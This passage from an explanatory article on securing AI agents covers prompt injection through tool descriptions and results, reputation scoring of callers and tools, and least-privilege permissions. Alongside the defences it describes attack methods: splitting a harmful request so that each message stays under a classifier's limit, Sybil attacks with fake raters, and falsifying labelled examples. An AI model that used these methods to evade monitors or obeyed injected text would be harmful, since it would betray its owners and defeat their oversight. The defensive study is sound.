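This rule protects settings and memory, but it would not stop an agent from obeying an injected order to forward a private file, because forwarding changes neither. A stricter system could require the owner's confirmation for any outgoing message after the agent has read outside text. That would catch the forwarded file, but it would also interrupt the agent every time it answered a customer's email.

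The labels matter because models are inconsistent about which text they obey. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) gave ten models identically worded malicious instructions in 98 test cases, either in the user's message or in text that came with a tool. The same tools were available in both conditions. Their developers advertised five of the models for work with tools or agents.

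| Models | Obeyed in the user's message | Obeyed in text from a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Five general-purpose models | 77.7% | 41.9% |
| Five models advertised for agents | 52.5% | 40.9% |

The general-purpose models gave much less weight to instructions from a tool than to instructions from the user, while the agent models treated the two more alike. One agent model, GPT-OSS 120B, followed the tool text more often than the user's message (47.3% versus 36.7%).

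Text from a tool can be a description, which tells the model what the tool does, or a result, such as the contents of a web page. When the wording was identical, the agent models followed 53.3% of the malicious instructions in descriptions and only 6.7% of those in results. Tool developers therefore have considerable influence over an agent without ever sending it a message, and owners who install a tool are in effect approving its developer as a sender. OpenClaw advises owners to load only plugins they explicitly trust.

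The low rate for tool results, 6.7%, is encouraging for agents that read email, but at that rate an attacker who sent 100 emails would succeed about seven times. All ten models date from 2024 and 2025, and Syed and Yasaei simulated the tool connections, so the rates for current agents may differ.

### Risk scores for people who use many agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, the same person attacked several agents in turn, and each agent had no information about the earlier attempts. A company that runs many agents could avoid this by keeping one shared record for each caller. NIST's trust algorithm already considers a request together with the history of the person or program behind it, and Chen and colleagues propose something similar for language models.

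The vLLM Semantic Router is software that sits between applications and models and chooses a model for each request. Some of its developers have proposed a reputation score tied to the caller's bearer token, the credential that accompanies every request. Blocked tool calls, safety warnings, failed identity checks and excessive use would count against the token, and older events would gradually count less. A caller with a poor score would get fewer tools, a smaller allowance of text and a model specialised in safety, and the agent's owner would get an alert. A caller who behaved well would gradually get more tools.

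A related proposal would add up weak warnings within a conversation. Suppose a classifier rates each message from 0 to 1 and flags those above 0.5. An attacker who spreads a harmful request over several messages might keep each one at 0.4. The router would keep a moving average of the ratings, for example

new score = 0.6 × old score + 0.4 × latest rating

Starting from zero, three messages rated 0.4 raise the score to 0.16, then 0.26, then 0.31. One such message from someone who usually gets ratings of 0.05 raises that person's score only to 0.19. A limit of 0.3 would therefore flag the attacker but not the other user. The limit has to be lower than the one for single messages, since an average of ratings of 0.4 cannot exceed 0.4. If the company kept the score by caller, it would also flag someone who sent one such message to each of three agents.

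Chen and colleagues cite a test of a similar method, which combined the highest rating in a conversation with an accumulation of smaller warnings. It caught 90.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about 7% of the flagged conversations would be attacks. A flag might therefore justify using a safer model for the next answer, but it would be weak grounds for cutting off an employee.

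Another limitation of switching to a safer model is that the new model still reads the attacker's earlier messages. Chen and colleagues suggest deleting the first suspicious message and everything after it, then continuing the conversation from that point. If the suspicion is wrong, the user loses the work in the deleted messages.

Usage limits may be less helpful than they appear. Chen and colleagues support them with a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which an outsider used 60,000 tokens over nine days. They also estimate that an ordinary ten-step agent task can use more than 40,000 tokens. A limit low enough to stop the outsider would therefore also stop someone who ran two such tasks in the same period.

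By March 2026, the project had built classifiers for single messages and a check for attacks spread over several messages. The caller score and the gradual widening of tool access were only research proposals. Restricting tools by credential was much closer to practice, since LiteLLM, a program that manages access to models, could already block a forbidden tool call or remove the tool from the list sent to the model.

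Chen and colleagues leave open how to compare a blocked tool call with a safety warning, and how quickly old events should count for less. They also ask whether it is safe to restore trust at all, because an attacker may behave well until the useful tools become available. With fixed permissions, an attacker can't gain tools by behaving well, but a new employee would have to ask for each additional tool.

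### Carrying reputation between services

A company's internal scores don't help when its agent deals with an unfamiliar agent from outside the company. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for such cases, where one agent hands a task to another. It distinguishes an agent's public reputation from the private trust that others place in it. Given the same good record, one company might let the agent draft an email, while another might refuse to let it move money.

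In the paper's framework, the trust a task requires depends on features such as whether anyone can check the result and undo the effects. A mathematical proof that software can verify requires little trust in its author, while a financial trade or a database deletion requires much more because the damage may be permanent. The paper also warns about long chains of delegation, in which each agent passes on a request that looks acceptable and nobody checks whether it still matches the original purpose. It proposes a design for future systems but does not report tests of one.

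Cairn is a working system for sharing such records. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a public store of ratings for data sources, tools and other agents. An agent can look up a tool before using it and submit a rating afterwards. The researchers also built an add-on for Anthropic's Claude Code in which a small model writes the ratings automatically. The store held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources when they tested its search.

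Cairn uses a version of the beta score. Each rating adds to a total of good evidence, g, or bad evidence, b, or partly to both, and these totals replace the counts of good and bad acts in the beta formula. The system then adjusts the result for the amount of evidence:

confidence = (g + b) / (g + b + 3)

score = confidence × beta score + (1 − confidence) × 0.5

A tool with no ratings has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero, so users can tell it from a mediocre one. A single rating of zero lowers that score only to 0.46, which limits the harm from one false complaint. Both totals halve every three days. The table shows what happens to an agent that gets ten ratings at once and none afterwards.

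| Time since the ratings | Score after ten perfect ratings | Score after ten ratings of zero | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 3 days | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 9 days | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

Forgetting ratings quickly suits tools that break and get repaired, but it is too lenient on attackers. After nine days without ratings, a harmful agent looks almost like a newcomer, so it has little need to change its name. Cairn stops recommending anything with a confidence below 0.3, so an honest agent also disappears from its recommendations after nine days without use.

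Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations. Agents that behaved well at first and then turned harmful were caught in 95% of cases before the simulation ended. Other users then mostly avoided these agents until the bad ratings faded, when they tried them again and gave them new bad ratings. False complaints did little harm while most raters were honest, but the system wrongly condemned nearly every honest agent once dishonest raters approached half of the total. An attacker could create that many raters by registering fake identities, known as a Sybil attack. Cairn requires an API key to submit ratings, which helps only if attackers cannot easily get many keys.

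How agents used the scores also affected how well the system worked. Chard and colleagues measured the detection of liars with an F1 score, which equals 1 when a system catches every liar and accuses nobody falsely. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when agents refused to deal with anyone below a fixed limit, because the refusals stopped new ratings and the system then lacked the evidence to identify liars. Favouring partners with higher scores still produced new ratings, but some agents had to deal with liars to provide them.

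Finding no warning in a search of the store also does not mean that a tool is safe. When the researchers searched by describing a task, the tool that an agent had used appeared among the first five results 65% of the time, but only 34% of the time if the tool had mostly bad ratings.

### Trust ratings made by a model

A language model could turn a collection of ratings into a decision with very few labelled examples. *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict whether one user would trust another from the ratings around them. On data from Bitcoin-Alpha, a trading platform, DeepSeek-V3 with only three labelled examples matched a specialised system trained on 19,348 labelled ratings.

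The predictions were easy to corrupt. Before any attack, DeepSeek-V3 scored about 61 out of 100 on a version of F1 that weights trusted and distrusted users equally. The table shows how many points it lost under attack and how many a defence restored.

| Attack | Points lost | Points restored | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse 30% of the nearby ratings | 10.8 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Reverse 30% and give them recent dates | 22.3 | 14.7 | 7.6 |
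| Falsify all three labelled examples | 35.7 | 29.1 | 6.6 |

Recent dates doubled the damage because the model gave more weight to recent events. Cairn's rapid forgetting could make it vulnerable in a similar way, since a burst of new false ratings counts for more than older honest ones. The defence, which included filtering ratings by date and adding examples of manipulation, worked well against the two strongest attacks, but the model still lost about seven points under each.

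A company could protect the three labelled examples by choosing them itself and keeping them away from users. The ratings are harder to protect because they come from the people being assessed and their associates. A model may therefore be useful for explaining a record to a human reviewer, but letting it decide alone which strangers' agents can access files is risky.

### The least privilege a task needs

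All these systems can misjudge a sender. Another approach is to give every request, including the owner's, only the access its task needs. An agent asked to summarise emails could read the inbox but not send messages or run commands. An injected instruction might still distort the summary, but the agent would have no tool for sending the emails to an attacker.

OpenClaw recommends starting with "the smallest access that still works" and widening it with experience. Its cautious sample settings let the agent send messages but block commands, file access and scheduled tasks. Another setting lets whoever deploys the agent list every permitted tool and action, and the list applies even to conversations the owner starts. OpenClaw makes the final check after any add-ons have had a chance to alter the request. The drawback is that the agent cannot use an unlisted tool until someone changes the list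 and restarts the Gateway.

The usual objection is that restricting an agent makes it less useful. OpenClaw's developers chose convenience in its ordinary settings, which let the agent run commands for a single trusted owner without asking for approval.

However, giving an agent fewer tools can sometimes help. Chen and colleagues cite ITR, a method that shows a model only the instructions and tools it seems to need for the next step. In its developers' own test, ITR reduced the text the model read at each step by about 95% and improved the model's choice of tools by about 32%. They designed ITR for efficiency, so the result does not measure security, but it suggests that a short list of tools need not make an agent worse at its job.

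The time an owner spends on permission requests depends on how well someone predicts what each task will require. Suppose an agent handles 200 tasks a week and its permissions are sufficient for 95% of them. If the other ten take a minute each, the owner spends ten minutes a week on them. If the permissions are sufficient for only 60%, the owner has to consider 80 requests and may start approving them without reading them.

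Asking only before irreversible actions would reduce these interruptions. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending it, and marking a database entry with deleting the database. The agent could draft the email or mark the entry without asking, but ask before sending the email or deleting the database. A sandbox can also replace some approvals. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that isolation matters most when its coding agent works with fewer permission prompts or runs unattended.

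Least privilege still needs to account for the sender. "Read the latest bank statement" requires the same file whether the owner or a stranger asks, so a rule based only on the task would give both of them access. The agent should have only the permissions that the sender is entitled to use and the task requires.

Chen and colleagues propose applying the same principle when one agent gives work to another. The second agent would receive a temporary credential listing the tools, budget and time it may use, and its own rules could reduce these further. If it passed part of the work to a third agent, it could not grant more permissions than it had. If an attacker got past the sender check by impersonating the owner and asked for a summary of one folder, the agent doing the work could read only that folder.
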